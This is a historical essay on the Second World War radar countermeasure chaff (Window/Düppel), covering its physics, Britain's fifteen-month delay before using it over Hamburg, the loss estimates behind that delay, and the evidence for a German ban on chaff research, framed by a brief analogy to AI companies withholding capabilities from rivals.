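# Chaff in the Second World War and the withholding of AI capabilities from rivals

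## Radar, night bombing and how chaff works

Chaff is a cloud of thin metal or metallised strips that an aircraft drops to fill enemy radar screens with false echoes. Air forces still use it today, but it dates from the Second World War, when the British code-named it Window and the Germans called it Düppel. By 1942 both countries understood how it worked and had bombers it could have protected. Each held it back, largely for fear that the other would copy it, until the Royal Air Force (RAF) dropped it on the way to Hamburg in July 1943. Companies that build artificial intelligence face a related choice when they develop something a competitor could quickly match. Historians can follow both sides' reasoning in the chaff case and see the results.

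### How radar finds an aircraft

A radar transmitter sends out short pulses of radio waves. When a pulse meets an aircraft, the metal scatters a little of it back, and a receiver picks up the echo. The delay gives the distance. Radio waves travel at about 300,000 kilometres a second, so an echo from 30 kilometres away arrives 0.0002 seconds after the pulse left. Operators in the 1940s read the delay off a cathode-ray tube, where the echo showed as a spike, and found the direction from where the antenna pointed. They could tell where an echo came from and how strong it was, but not what had produced it.

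British bombers flew to Germany at night because their losses by day had been too high, but radar took away much of the protection of darkness. The main German early-warning radar in early 1942 was Freya, with stations across Germany and occupied Europe. Price (1985), in *The Evolution of Electronic Warfare Equipment and Techniques in the USA*, gives its frequency as 125 megahertz (MHz), which corresponds to a wavelength of 2.4 metres. Hepcke, an engineer who examined captured Allied radars for the German aviation research institute, records in the chronology *The Radar War* that a Freya located a group of aircraft 113 kilometres away in December 1939. But Freya's bearings were too coarse to aim a gun by.

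Anti-aircraft batteries aimed their guns and searchlights with the Würzburg, a radar that worked at 560 MHz. This let gunners fire at bombers they had not seen. The Würzburg had a three-metre dish, a range of about 30 kilometres against aircraft, and one operator. The Giant Würzburg had similar electronics but a 7.5-metre dish, which doubled the range and narrowed the beam. The Luftwaffe, the German air force, used it mainly to direct night fighters.

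From the end of 1941, General Josef Kammhuber organised these radars into a chain of control stations under the name Himmelbett ("four-poster bed"). Each station had one Freya and two Giant Würzburgs. The Freya gave warning that bombers were coming. One Giant Würzburg then tracked a single bomber while the other tracked a single German fighter. A radar measures distance along its own line of sight, so the station's crew had to convert each reading into a height and a point on the map. A wartime British intelligence report, quoted in *Seeburg Tisch*, called this procedure "elaborate". The crew plotted both aircraft on one table, and a controller directed the fighter towards the bomber by radio. For the last two or three kilometres, the fighter's crew relied on their own small radar, the Lichtenstein, which worked at 490 MHz. Few aircraft carried it at first. Hepcke dates the first success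 with it to August 1941, and Price still lists it as under service test in the spring of 1942.

A Himmelbett station could guide only one fighter at a time, and only out to about 60 kilometres. The RAF exploited this by sending its bombers through in a dense stream, so that most of them crossed a station's area while its fighter was busy with another bomber. The German defences were also vulnerable because the guns, searchlights, fighter controllers and fighters all depended on radars with wavelengths between about 54 and 61 centimetres. Interference in that narrow band would disrupt nearly every stage of an interception after the first warning.

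### Why half a wavelength

When a radio wave passes over a metal strip, its alternating electric field drives electrons back and forth along the strip's length. In most strips the current stays small. But if the strip is about half a wavelength long, the current travels to the end and back in time for each new push from the field to reinforce it. This effect, called resonance, makes the current build up, and the strip acts like a small transmitting antenna, sending energy out again at the radar's frequency.

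The Würzburg radar worked at 560 million cycles a second. Dividing the speed of light, 300 million metres a second, by that frequency gives a wavelength of 0.536 metres, half of which is just under 27 centimetres. The British strip was 27 centimetres long and 2 centimetres wide, and was made of paper backed with aluminium foil.

The Independent's *Obituary* of the physicist Joan Curran quotes a rule of thumb from the memoirs of R. V. Jones, the physicist who headed scientific intelligence at the British Air Ministry: a resonant strip reflects roughly as much as a square sheet of metal whose sides are half a wavelength. A strip of 27 by 2 centimetres has an area of 54 square centimetres, and the equivalent square has 729, so resonance makes the strip reflect like a sheet more than thirteen times its size. By Jones's estimate, a few hundred strips reflected as much as a Lancaster, the RAF's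 main heavy bomber. The Americans used more strips per bomber. In Smithsonian magazine's *Fred Whipple Figured Out How to Hide Airplanes From Enemy Radar*, the museum curator Roger Connor describes packets of 1,000 narrow strands, later 3,000, each packet giving the echo of one B-17 bomber. Some gap between Jones's estimate and practice is to be expected, because real strips tumble as they fall, many lie at the wrong angle to the wave, and some stick together.

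### How the strips hide a stream of bombers

The British plan was for the leading aircraft to throw out a packet weighing about a pound every minute or so. Each packet burst in the air, and the light strips sank slowly enough to keep reflecting radar for many minutes. A bomber at 200 miles an hour covers more than three miles in a minute, so one aircraft alone would have left a line of widely spaced echoes, each looking like a bomber on radar. The aircraft behind it filled the gaps with their own packets. Jones compared the result to a smokescreen.

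Chaff had to be dropped in large numbers because a single decoy does not fool an operator for long. Hepcke describes a German test in which a reflector hung from a parachute looked like an aircraft on a Würzburg until the operator noticed that it stayed where it was. Chaff has the same flaw, because it loses the aircraft's speed almost at once and then only drifts with the wind. An operator can wait to see whether one doubtful echo moves, but he cannot pick out the few bombers among hundreds of echoes that overlap and keep multiplying. A Himmelbett station could not work without picking out a bomber, because it had to keep its beam on one particular aircraft from start to finish.

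The 27-centimetre strips had little effect on Freya radar, whose 2.4-metre waves called for strips 1.2 metres long. The RAF relied on Mandrel against Freya, an electronic jammer that its bombers carried from December 1942. Chaff also gave no protection to an aircraft flying alone, well away from the cloud.

### Why British radar was open to the same trick

The physics gave neither side an advantage, because a strip half as long as any radar's wavelength will resonate with its signal. In the table, the German frequencies come from Price and the British wavelengths from Hepcke. The last column gives half the wavelength.

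| Radar | Use | Wavelength | Resonant strip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freya (German) | Early warning | 2.4 m | 1.2 m |
| Würzburg, Giant Würzburg (German) | Guns, searchlights, fighter control | 53.6 cm | 27 cm |
| Lichtenstein (German) | Night fighters | 61 cm | 31 cm |
| Chain Home (British) | Early warning | 12 m | 6 m |
| Chain Home Low (British) | Finding low-flying aircraft | 1.5 m | 75 cm |
| Air Interception, 1940 model (British) | Night fighters | 1.4 m | 70 cm |
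| Air Interception Mark VII (British) | Night fighters | 9 cm | 4.5 cm |

Chain Home was fairly safe from chaff because the six-metre strips needed against it would have been awkward to drop. Chain Home Low and the older night-fighter radar were vulnerable. Their wavelengths were as close to each other as those of the Würzburg and the Lichtenstein, so strips of a single length, 70 to 75 centimetres, would have worked against both British radars.

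The newer sets, which worked at 9 centimetres, were harder to deceive with chaff. By Jones's rule, the reflection from a resonant strip grows with the square of the wavelength, so imitating the same bomber takes roughly 240 times as many strips at 9 centimetres as at 1.4 metres. Each strip is much shorter, but the total length of foil still rises about fifteenfold. In early 1942 these sets were only beginning to come off the production line.

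British commanders had also just seen their own radar fail. On 12 February 1942 two German battle cruisers, the *Scharnhorst* and the *Gneisenau*, sailed up the English Channel in daylight while transmitters on the French coast jammed the British coastal radars. Many of the operators had never seen heavy jamming and, as Price recounts, reported the clutter as faulty equipment or local interference. Their superiors understood too late. Chaff would target the same weakness in the British defences, using foil instead of transmitters.

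### Who thought of it

In Britain the idea is almost as old as radar. In 1937 Gerald Touch, who worked on radar with its British pioneer Robert Watson-Watt, suggested that wires hanging from balloons or parachutes might swamp a radar with false echoes. Jones proposed something similar around the same time, and it is unclear from the surviving accounts who deserves credit for which version. Radars in 1937 used such long wavelengths that the wires would have needed to be at least ten feet long. British intelligence later learned that the main German sets worked at around 50 centimetres, which meant a light strip would be enough. In 1941 Jones persuaded Frederick Lindemann (Lord Cherwell), Churchill's scientific adviser, to allow trials. Joan Curran ran them at the Telecommunications Research Establishment, the British radar laboratory, in late 1941 and early 1942. She tried everything from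 plain wires to notebook-sized sheets that could have doubled as propaganda leaflets, and the laboratory settled on strips. By April 1942, according to The Independent, Bomber Command had enough material to begin.

German engineers came up with chaff independently. Hepcke dates trials with reflecting strips by the electronics firm Telefunken, on the Baltic coast, to 1941. Other accounts put the first German tests at around 1942, on the Düppel estate near Berlin, which gave chaff its German code name. In Japan, a naval officer, Lieutenant Commander Sudo Hajime, devised *giman-shi*, "deceiving paper". The Japanese navy used it in night fighting over the Solomon Islands in mid-1943, so the use of chaff over Hamburg may have been the first in Europe but not in the war.

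The United States seems unlikely to have invented chaff independently, though histories often list it among the independent inventors. Frederick Terman, who headed the American laboratory for radar countermeasures, learned of Window when he visited Britain in the spring of 1942. His staff contributed theory. Terman asked the antenna specialist L. J. Chu to calculate how strips of various shapes scatter radio waves, then gave the results to the astronomer Fred Whipple. Whipple noticed from them that a pound of foil reflects most when cut into resonant strips, the narrower the better. Secrecy had stopped American test drops that summer, so Terman's laboratory passed the finding to the British. Price reports that British tests confirmed it. Bournemouth University's *Radar Recollections* gives the best size against the Würzburg as 10 inches by an eighth of an inch, a third or less of the width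 that Curran's group had first favoured.

At least three countries came up with chaff independently within a few years. This is unsurprising, since half-wavelength conductors were standard in radio antennas and an engineer who could build a radar knew enough to think of using them against one. The only secret needed was the enemy's wavelength, and both sides had it. German scientists worked out the positions and wavelengths of the British coastal stations in two weeks in 1940, and later recovered a complete British airborne set from a captured aircraft. British paratroops took the main parts of a Würzburg radar from Bruneval, on the French coast, in February 1942. Hepcke writes that the British learned from these parts that the operator could not change the radar's frequency.

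RAF Museum's *Window Bundle* describes chaff as "a cheap and simple radio countermeasure". One of the laboratory's directors recalled that an American electronic jammer built to defeat the same Würzburg cost about $5,000 apiece in its first production run. Japan, however, was so short of aluminium that it could make little chaff. Using chaff also revealed how it worked, because anyone who picked up a fallen strip could measure it and work out the wavelength it was meant for. Whipple worried about disclosure even before the strips left the factory, so he had a machine designed that let the military cut foil near the front without commercial manufacturers learning the length.

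### Three terms

Chaff was a military device from the start, and it was awkward to own because either side could use it in the same way and for the same purpose. It was not "dual-use" in the ordinary sense, which describes something with both civilian or protective uses and military or harmful ones, such as a chemical that makes both fertiliser and explosives. People sometimes also apply the term to technologies that can be turned against their inventors.

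Mutual restraint means that each of two rivals refrains from using something because it expects the other to reply in kind. Tacit restraint is mutual restraint without any agreement or communication. Britain and Germany had no agreement about chaff, but according to the RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window*, each feared that using it would give the other a weapon against its own radar. Whether this amounts to mutual restraint depends on what each knew about the other. The Science Museum Group's *Packet containing sheets of uncut radar-jamming foil ("window")* says that neither side was sure the other had the technique. A government in that position is protecting a secret, and has no particular reason to think that its enemy is deliberately holding back.

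## Britain's decisions on chaff, April 1942 to July 1943

At first the British were willing to reveal Window by using it. In April 1942 the Air Staff, the RAF's planning headquarters, asked for permission to drop it over Germany at once. On 27 April the Chiefs of Staff, who headed the three armed services, agreed, knowing that the Germans could use the strips just as easily. The government reversed the decision early in May, and Bomber Command did not use Window until 24 July 1943, almost fifteen months after the first approval. In between, ministers, commanders and scientists argued about it several times, and their reasons for waiting changed.

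### Approval and reversal

The Air Staff wanted Window because the German night defences were improving. Bomber Command lost 1.9 per cent of the aircraft it sent out at night in February 1942, 3.5 per cent in March and 3.7 per cent in April. A crew had to fly thirty operations to complete a tour. If 4 per cent of crews were lost on each operation, only about 29 in 100 would finish (0.96³⁰), and at 7 per cent only about 11 would. According to RAF studies cited in O'Dell's *To What Extent Did Royal Air Force Employment of Electronic Warfare Contribute*, losses of 5 per cent over three months would reduce a bomber force's effectiveness to an unacceptable level, and losses of 7 per cent would make it ineffective.

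The Chiefs of Staff considered what would happen if the Germans used Window in return. But they thought of Window mainly as a defence against the radar that aimed anti-aircraft guns, and they believed that the radar on British guns worked at a frequency "practically immune" to it. They planned to replace this equipment with a more precise radar that Window would affect, and they accepted that they might have to give up this improvement. The American representative was less comfortable and wanted the Combined Chiefs of Staff, the joint British and American command, to consider the matter first, because a device that helped attackers might endanger the Panama Canal.

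Lord Cherwell, who had allowed the trials in 1941, then pointed out that Window might also blind the radar in British night fighters, a risk the Chiefs had largely overlooked. This was a serious objection while the fighters still relied on older, vulnerable sets. Cherwell met Sir Archibald Sinclair, the minister responsible for the RAF, and Sir Arthur Harris, who had recently taken over Bomber Command. After this meeting the government postponed Window so that scientists could investigate.

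Cherwell did not habitually exaggerate the German threat. In 1940 he argued that British intelligence was overestimating the Luftwaffe's strength. A judge looked into the dispute, and the resulting assessment cut the official estimate by a quarter, as R. V. Jones recalled in a lecture published by the Royal Air Force Historical Society (1987).

The threat was also real in May 1942, when the Luftwaffe was bombing historic English towns in the Baedeker raids. It bombed Exeter on the night of 3 May, within days of Cherwell's meeting, according to *The Dwindling Threat*, a history of the German air offensive of 1942 and 1943. At the start of these raids about half of the German bombs were hitting their targets. The share fell to about 13 per cent only when the British began to jam the radio beams that guided the bombers. Jones says the British had prepared the jamming in advance but failed to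 use it for the first fortnight. People in government therefore had fresh evidence that German bombers could still do damage when British countermeasures did not work.

Window also offered less benefit then than it did later. At the beginning of 1942, RAF analysts estimated that night fighters destroyed only about 1 per cent of the bombers that Bomber Command sent out. For these reasons, it was reasonable to pause for a few weeks to find out how badly Window would affect British fighters. Historians of the bombing campaign have judged the decision more harshly, because the German air offensive was shrinking while the British one was growing. Their argument seems stronger with each month after May, and the government had much less excuse for still waiting a year later.

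### A secret that was already out

The reversal came so late that many people in the RAF already knew about Window and were gossiping about it. Soon afterwards, a cartoon inspired by Window appeared in the *Daily Mirror*, a popular newspaper, and annoyed the Air Staff. Officials decided to spread a rumour that Window had failed completely in its trials. The rumour would have made little difference even if German intelligence had believed it, because German engineers had already tested strips of their own.

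The British soon learned that the Germans understood the idea. On 24 October 1942 Jones's intelligence section reported that this was "certain". In a memorandum of 31 October Sir Henry Tizard, a scientist who had helped to organise Britain's air defences before the war, concluded from the report that there was no longer a secret to protect and argued that Bomber Command should use Window immediately.

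Jones also concluded that Britain no longer had any reason to hold back Window for fear of teaching the Germans about it. In a 1947 lecture reprinted as CIA's *Scientific Intelligence*, he said that his section had found out in December 1942 that the Germans knew about Window but were frightened to use it. According to a note to the lecture, the evidence was an intercepted message.

This was correct, but it answered only those who worried about teaching the Germans something new. Others worried that the Germans would start using something they already had, and intelligence that the Germans understood Window could even strengthen that worry. If the Germans had the strips and were afraid to go first, a British attack with Window might remove their reason for holding back. Tizard and Jones still had a good case, but it had to rest on a comparison of what each side would lose once both were using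 Window. That depended on how many bombers each could send and how much each relied on radar to stop the other's.

### The meeting of November 1942

Sir Charles Portal, who headed the RAF as Chief of the Air Staff, called a meeting on 4 November to reconsider. Sir Sholto Douglas, who commanded the fighters that defended Britain, attended. He had written to the Air Ministry in September to warn what German use of Window would do to his night fighters, and he repeated the warning at the meeting. Harris sent a deputy, Air Vice-Marshal Robert Saundby, and Tizard did not attend.

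Saundby did not ask for Window. He said that Bomber Command was already causing considerable disruption by sending 300 or more bombers an hour over a target, too many for the German defences to deal with. The attack on Cologne on 30 May 1942, in which Bomber Command sent more than a thousand aircraft in three waves, offered some support for this. O'Dell reports that the first wave lost 4.8 per cent of its aircraft, the second 4.1 per cent and the third 1.9 per cent, as would be expected if the defences were gradually becoming overwhelmed. But the German gunners still picked out individual bombers, and probably shot down about sixteen over the city. In any case, the success of these tactics was hardly a reason to do without Window, because the dense bomber stream Saundby described would have been ideal for it.

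With Douglas arguing against Window and nobody arguing strongly for it, the meeting postponed it again.

Harris's failure to push harder for Window is hard to explain. Jones recalled that he and his colleagues had some difficulty persuading Bomber Command that anti-aircraft guns were not the main cause of its losses. If Harris also blamed the guns, he would have underestimated how much Window could do. But a month before the meeting he had written to Douglas suggesting that British Mosquito fighters fly among his bombers to attack German night fighters, so he clearly took the night fighters seriously. He may have wanted to save Window for the spring, since the main campaigning season of 1942 was over. He was also cautious about deception in general. In 1941, as Portal's deputy chief, he had refused to let Jones send false radio messages to German bombers, arguing that the British might give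 away more than they gained. Harris wrote in his memoirs that using Window in August 1940 would have been idiotic, but that by 1942 he was certain the time had come to take the risk. He does not explain why his deputy failed to say so in November.

By this time the case for waiting was weaker than in May. The Chiefs of Staff no longer expected a German invasion in the coming year. British night fighters were also moving to the newer short-wave radars, which were harder to deceive. The RAF could not replace every old radar at once, so Douglas's concern still applied, but to fewer and fewer aircraft.

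Meanwhile, bomber losses had risen. On raids against the main German targets between August and October 1942, Bomber Command lost 5.3 per cent of its aircraft, compared with 3.2 per cent in the same months of 1941. The 1942 rate was above the level that the RAF, in its studies, considered unacceptable if it continued for three months. Balloons to Drones, a website on the history of air power, reports that fighters destroyed 305 Bomber Command aircraft between July and December 1942, or 2.3 per cent of all those sent out. The RAF estimated a higher rate of losses to fighters for that summer, at more than 3.5 per cent. If ground or airborne radar guided half of the fighters responsible, as the Air Staff later believed, Window might have saved up to 150 aircraft in those six months. This figure is rough, because some of the 305 were lost in daylight and because German fighter crews would sometimes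 have found their targets anyway.

Bomber Command did introduce other countermeasures that winter. On the night of 6 December it used its Mandrel jammers for the first time, together with Tinsel, a device that broadcast the noise of a bomber's engines on the radio channels German controllers used to direct their fighters. O'Dell gives the loss rate that night as 3.7 per cent. The Germans could copy jamming too, but they had been jamming British radar since at least February 1942, so the British had less reason to fear prompting them to start.

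### What the Air Staff expected to save

In March 1943 Bomber Command began a long series of attacks on the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region. Bomber losses were now so heavy that the Air Staff had to calculate what Window might be worth. In a memorandum of 28 March, it judged that night fighters had caused 70 per cent of the losses to enemy action and anti-aircraft guns the other 30 per cent. It then estimated how much of each share depended on radar.

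| Cause of loss | Share of losses to enemy action | Part that depended on radar | Radar-dependent share of all losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night fighters | 70% | One half | 35% |
| Anti-aircraft guns | 30% | Two-thirds | 20% |
| Total | 100% | | 55% |

The Air Staff concluded that Window would save at least 35 per cent of the bombers that the Germans were shooting down, or 1.7 per cent of all sorties (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft). This implies a loss rate of about 4.9 per cent, close to the rate for the whole campaign against the Ruhr, in which Bomber Command lost 872 aircraft in 18,506 sorties, or 4.7 per cent.

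Cutting the loss rate by 1.7 percentage points, from 4.9 to 3.2 per cent, would have raised the number of crews surviving thirty operations from about 22 in 100 to about 38.

Historians have criticised the estimate for assuming that the German defences would achieve nothing once Window had disrupted their radar. The criticism is fair for the night fighters, because pilots without radar guidance could still find some bombers by moonlight or in the glow of fires and searchlights. But if the Air Staff had also assumed that every radar-guided gun would become useless, it should have arrived at 55 per cent. It seems either to have left the guns out of the final figure or to have expected Window to prevent about two-thirds of the losses that depended on radar. In the second case, the estimate was less extreme than its critics suggest.

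Basil Dickins, of Bomber Command's operational research section, similarly thought that Window might save one in three of the aircraft the Command was losing to the enemy. Cherwell expected a smaller saving but does not seem to have doubted that there would be one.

The Air Ministry also estimated how many aircraft the Luftwaffe could send against Britain in a new offensive, and it cut these estimates sharply in June.

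| German effort against Britain | Estimate in spring 1943 | Estimate in June 1943 |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range bombers, maximum effort | 150–200 | 75–100 |
| Long-range bombers, kept up for three or four nights | 50–75 | 30–40 |
| Long-range bombers, kept up steadily | 20–25 | 10–15 |
| Fighter-bombers, maximum effort | 60 | 20–25 |
| Fighter-bombers, kept up for three or four nights | 40–50 | 15 |
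| Fighter-bombers, kept up steadily | 10–15 | 5–10 |

By comparison, Bomber Command sent 826 aircraft to Dortmund on the night of 23 May 1943. Even on the higher estimates from that spring, the Luftwaffe could not have sent a third as many in its largest single attack, and it could have sustained attacks only a small fraction of the size of the Dortmund raid. In 1942 the British could reasonably say that they did not know how badly German bombers using Window might hurt them. By the spring of 1943 they had put a low upper limit on the attack, because Germany had few bombers, even if Window might give each one a better chance of getting through.

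### Strips of the wrong size

Portal called another conference for 2 April 1943. This time Harris attended in person, and Air Marshal Trafford Leigh-Mallory, who had succeeded Douglas at Fighter Command, sent a deputy. Harris warned that his losses would rise further without Window. The conference agreed to recommend that Bomber Command start using it on 1 May.

In both November and April, the commander who attended in person got the decision on Window that suited his force, and in November nobody with Harris's authority was there to challenge Douglas. But the evidence on losses was also much stronger in April, so attendance alone does not explain the decisions.

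The conference also discovered that Bomber Command was not ready. Manufacturers were producing too little Window, and in the wrong size. An official from the Ministry of Aircraft Production said that a machine to release the packets automatically would not be supplied for another eighteen months. Until then, one member of each crew would have to push them out by hand, which would take up almost all of his time.

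The government had meant to keep Window in reserve but had let it become unavailable, which was embarrassing because Bomber Command had apparently had enough material to begin in April 1942. Tests had since shown that much narrower strips worked better than the original ones, which may partly explain the problem over size. The long postponement probably mattered too, because neither the ministry nor the manufacturers had much reason to treat Window as urgent while nobody knew when, or whether, the RAF would use it.

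The conference ordered more Window in the correct size. Portal also authorised Harris to make private arrangements for automatic launchers so that he would not have to wait for the ministry.

### Waiting for Sicily

The Chiefs of Staff did not accept the date of 1 May and decided that Bomber Command should wait to use chaff until after the Allied invasion of Sicily, planned for that summer. For security reasons they left this decision out of their normal records, and the evidence for it is a minute of 14 May.

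The Chiefs' main concern was presumably that the Germans would copy Window and use it in the Mediterranean, where an invasion fleet would need radar to warn it of air attack. This was a better reason for delay than the general fear of raids on Britain. One successful attack on the ships crowded together off the beaches could have done enormous damage, and the ships would be there for a limited time, so the delay would be limited too. On the other hand, the Luftwaffe would have had to find the strips, make its own and get them to its crews in the Mediterranean in about ten weeks. This was possible, because German engineers already understood Window, but the Chiefs were accepting certain losses over Germany to avoid a danger that might not appear.

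Cherwell had also begun to change his mind. On 17 June he told Churchill that "the time is rapidly approaching" when Britain should allow the use of Window. But he too advised waiting until it could no longer endanger the plans for the Mediterranean.

Bomber Command had few other ways to reduce its losses in the meantime. The guns on its aircraft were too small to do much damage to German fighters. In June, Fighter Command began regular operations to hunt those fighters, more than eight months after Harris had suggested it, but it used Beaufighters instead of the faster Mosquitoes he had wanted. The Beaufighters carried a receiver called Serrate, which picked up German night-fighter radar from as far as 80 to 100 miles away. It showed the direction of the German aircraft but not their distance. By early September the Beaufighters had flown 233 sorties and detected German radar about 1,180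 times. They got close enough to fight on only 20 of these occasions and claimed to have destroyed 13 aircraft. The German fighters were often too fast for the Beaufighters.

### What the last delay cost, and who paid

Between 1 April and 14 July 1943, the British lost 858 bombers over Europe and the Germans lost an estimated 27 over Britain. Portal calculated that if both sides had used Window in this period, it might have saved 230 British bombers and 16 German ones. He used different totals for the losses, 682 British long-range bombers and 26 German bombers. On 15 July the Chiefs of Staff gave a higher figure of 286 British bombers saved, which they noted was equal to a quarter of Bomber Command's front-line strength.

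The two estimates rest on nearly the same assumption, that Window would save about one bomber in three. The Chiefs' 286 is exactly a third of 858, and Portal's 230 is just over a third of 682. Nobody had yet tested this assumption in battle. Portal assumed a larger saving for the Germans, about three aircraft in five, which favoured the argument for waiting.

On other points the estimates leaned towards using Window. Both began on 1 April, but on 2 April the RAF learned that its supplies were inadequate and the wrong size, so Bomber Command could not have saved a full third of its losses from the first night, whatever the Chiefs of Staff had decided. Portal also took the number of German attacks as fixed. If Window had made it safer to bomb Britain, the Luftwaffe might have done so more often, and the number of German bombers saved does not measure the damage they would have done to British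 towns. The low estimates of German strength suggest that allowing for these effects would not have reversed his conclusion, but they were what opponents of Window were worried about.

By the Chiefs' figures, each week of delay led to the loss of about 19 bombers. A Lancaster, Halifax or Stirling carried seven men, so this could mean around 130 men a week. The crews knew their losses were high, but they had no say in whether to use Window, and secrecy would have made it impossible to ask them. They depended on Harris and Portal to speak for them. Most of the people who argued for delay had other responsibilities. Douglas had to defend Britain from bombers, Herbert Morrison, the Minister of Home Security, had to protect its civilians, and the Chiefs of Staff had to plan an invasion. Each had good reason to worry about German use of Window and would have received much of the blame if it succeeded,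 but nobody would have blamed them in the same way for bombers lost on raids against the Ruhr.

British decision-makers also left the people of the Ruhr out of their calculation, except as targets. Several hundred more aircraft in Bomber Command would have meant heavier raids on them.

Jones was unusual in feeling responsible to two groups who were not represented at the meetings. He did not want to see the crews lost, and he felt he owed something to the agents and airmen who had risked their lives to find out how the German defences worked. He argued that the RAF would waste their efforts if it did not use their information. By July 1943 he and his colleagues had been pressing for the use of Window for at least six months.

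### The decision of 15 July 1943

Allied troops landed in Sicily on 10 July. Five days later Churchill held a meeting to settle whether to use Window, with Portal and Morrison among those present. Jones recalled that Portal took him to see the Prime Minister for what he described as the Air Ministry's final fight over Window.

The Chiefs of Staff now wanted Bomber Command to use Window as soon as the landings were secure. Morrison was still reluctant. British civilians had endured months of heavy bombing in 1940 and 1941, and he feared that new attacks would strain the civil defence services. He suggested that the Allies first bomb German airfields in western Europe to reduce the danger, and said he would have to raise the matter in the War Cabinet.

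Morrison's caution is easier to understand given how badly officials had predicted the effects of bombing before. At the start of the war, the government had worked with enormous estimates of the casualties London would suffer in the first week. Jones later learned that an intelligence officer, asked for a figure at very short notice, had produced them by assuming that every available German bomber would fly round the clock, stopping only for fuel and bombs. The officer had not expected anyone to take the result seriously. A minister who had seen both the exaggerated forecasts and the real raids might well have distrusted a new assurance that the danger was small.

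But Portal had much better evidence in 1943 than anyone had in 1939. He told Morrison that the German bomber force was "weak, badly trained and fully extended", and that attacking its airfields would waste effort. The estimates from June supported him. By then the Germans understood Window, the landings had begun, and the Luftwaffe could keep up attacks by only a couple of dozen aircraft. Of the reasons given since May 1942 for holding Window back, only Morrison's fear for civilians was left, and the Air Ministry's figures gave it little support.

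Churchill decided the subject was too technical for the War Cabinet and said he would take responsibility himself. This kept the decision from a larger group of ministers, who might have delayed Window again. Morrison then agreed. On 16 July the Air Ministry told Bomber Command that it could use Window from 23 July. Bomber Command made no major raid that night, and only training crews flew, dropping leaflets over France. The next night, it sent 791 aircraft to Hamburg with orders to drop one bundle of Window a minute as they approached and left.

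## What Germany knew, and whether the restraint was mutual

German radar engineers understood what the strips that fell around Hamburg were. Some of them had worked on the same idea at least a year earlier, and probably two or three, before they were ordered to stop. The evidence from the German side, mainly a list of dates and the recollections of a few engineers, does not fit very well with the standoff that histories of the war often describe, in which Britain and Germany each held chaff back for fear of a reply in kind. It is also much thinner than the British evidence, which includes minutes, memoranda and estimates of losses.

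### The German timetable

The list of dates comes from the papers of Fritz Trenkle, a historian of German wartime radio. CDV&T, a Dutch foundation that studies German communications technology, summarises it on its page *Düppel considerations*. Trenkle dated the list by hand to about December 1943, so its compiler was probably writing after Hamburg, when several people had reason to show they had given a warning.

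| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 January 1942 | A "professors' conference" considers how to counter chaff |
| 22 August 1941 (year doubtful) | A. E. Hoffmann-Heyden points out that chaff can jam radar |
| 29 October 1942 | A section of the air ministry calls for immediate countermeasures |
| 18 November 1942 | A Dr Stützer speaks about countermeasures |
| 10 December 1942 | Hans Plendl, the new coordinator of radar research, receives orders to begin work on them |
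| 6 January 1943 | The Luftwaffe test establishment at Werneuchen reports on chaff and suggests a way to counter it |
| 24–25 July 1943 | Bomber Command uses Window over Hamburg |
| 10 August 1943 | Engineers demonstrate a countermeasure at Werneuchen |

It seems more likely than not that the August entry contains a typing error, because it comes between January and October 1942 in the summary, where a warning from August 1942 would belong. CDV&T leaves the question open. If it is an error, the list contains nothing from before 1942, and the case for earlier German work depends on other sources, such as Hepcke, who dates Telefunken's trials on the Baltic to 1941.

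The code name Düppel may come from the Düppel estate near Berlin, but Trenkle told CDV&T shortly before he died in 1996 that it came from the battle of Düppel, in Schleswig-Holstein, and belonged to a series of code names taken from old battlefields and other places associated with war. If he was right, historians can't use the name to work out where or when the strips were tested.

General Wolfgang Martini, the Luftwaffe's head of signals, became special commissioner for radar in November 1941, according to Flachowsky's study of how Germany organised its radar research, *Der Bevollmächtigte für Hochfrequenzforschung des Reichsforschungsrates* (2005). Hepcke adds that Martini began by calling a conference of professors, because the armed forces had had almost no contact with the universities about radar. This was presumably the January 1942 conference on Trenkle's list. If so, chaff was among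 the first problems that Martini put to the academics.

The call for immediate action came five days after British intelligence reported that the Germans understood chaff, and two days before Tizard urged the RAF to start dropping it. Nothing suggests that either side knew what the other was discussing that week. The officials who wrote the German request either had not heard the British rumour that Window had failed its trials or did not believe it.

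### How good is the evidence for Göring's order?

Most accounts hold Hermann Göring, the commander of the Luftwaffe, responsible for stopping the German work. Hepcke writes that after Telefunken's trials in 1941, Göring ordered an immediate end to all tests "to prevent betrayal". Hepcke was in a good position to hear about this, since he worked for the institute that had tried hanging a reflector from a parachute. But he was writing after the war, and he gives no reference for this order, though he does for many other events in his chronology.

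The other main witness is Professor Scherzer, the scientific controller of Plendl's research office. Allied officers questioned him in Munich on 14 May 1945, less than a week after Germany surrendered. *Interrogation of Prof. Scherzer of the BHF* (Friend, Maddison and colleagues, 1945) reports him as saying that Germany had started work on chaff in 1940, but that after a short time all work "and even discussion of it was forbidden", in case the British learned of it and used it against Germany. The published digest of the interrogation does not mention Göring. Scherzer had spent the earlier part of the war with the navy, so he may have been repeating what colleagues had told him.

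The ban and the reason for it are fairly certain, because Hepcke's and Scherzer's accounts agree on both and neither man seems to have relied on the other. Göring's personal role is plausible but less certain, because the evidence for it comes mainly from Hepcke. Some histories add that Göring had the papers locked away. Neither Hepcke nor Scherzer mentions this, though a ban on discussion would have had much the same effect.

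The date of the ban is the weakest part of the story. Scherzer's account points to 1940 or soon after, and Hepcke's to 1941. Both are hard to reconcile with Trenkle's list, which includes a conference of professors on how to counter chaff in January 1942. The conference could hardly have taken place if nobody was allowed to talk about chaff. The ban may have come later that year, which would explain why the list has at most one entry between January and October. It may also have applied only to developing chaff as a weapon, or Martini may have had permission to consult a small group.

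Martini would be the best witness on this, since any such order would have affected his department. British interrogators questioned him in 1945, and CDV&T's *Selection of various Felkin reports* lists the report among a large collection at the National Archives in Kew. Historians hardly knew about much of that collection until recently.

Scherzer described another reason why German research stopped. Around 1941 the authorities were so confident of winning the war that they closed down projects that could not be finished within a year, including work on centimetre-wave radar. This does not explain the ban on chaff, which was cheap and quick to develop. Slowness would also have been no reason to forbid people from discussing a project.

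The order was reasonable on its own terms, because the RAF could have copied a German strip as soon as somebody picked one up. Göring's mistake, if the decision was his, was to assume that the British needed to get the idea from Germany. They already had it, so the order could only stop other Germans from learning about it.

### What the secrecy cost the German defences

To build a defence against chaff, engineers have to drop some so they can see how it looks on a Würzburg radar, try out different circuits, and train operators to recognise it. Strips from these tests would have fallen where farmers or foreign workers could find them, and the engineers would have had to explain the problem to manufacturers and radar crews. A ban meant to stop the British from hearing about chaff therefore also stopped most of the work that would have protected German radar from it.

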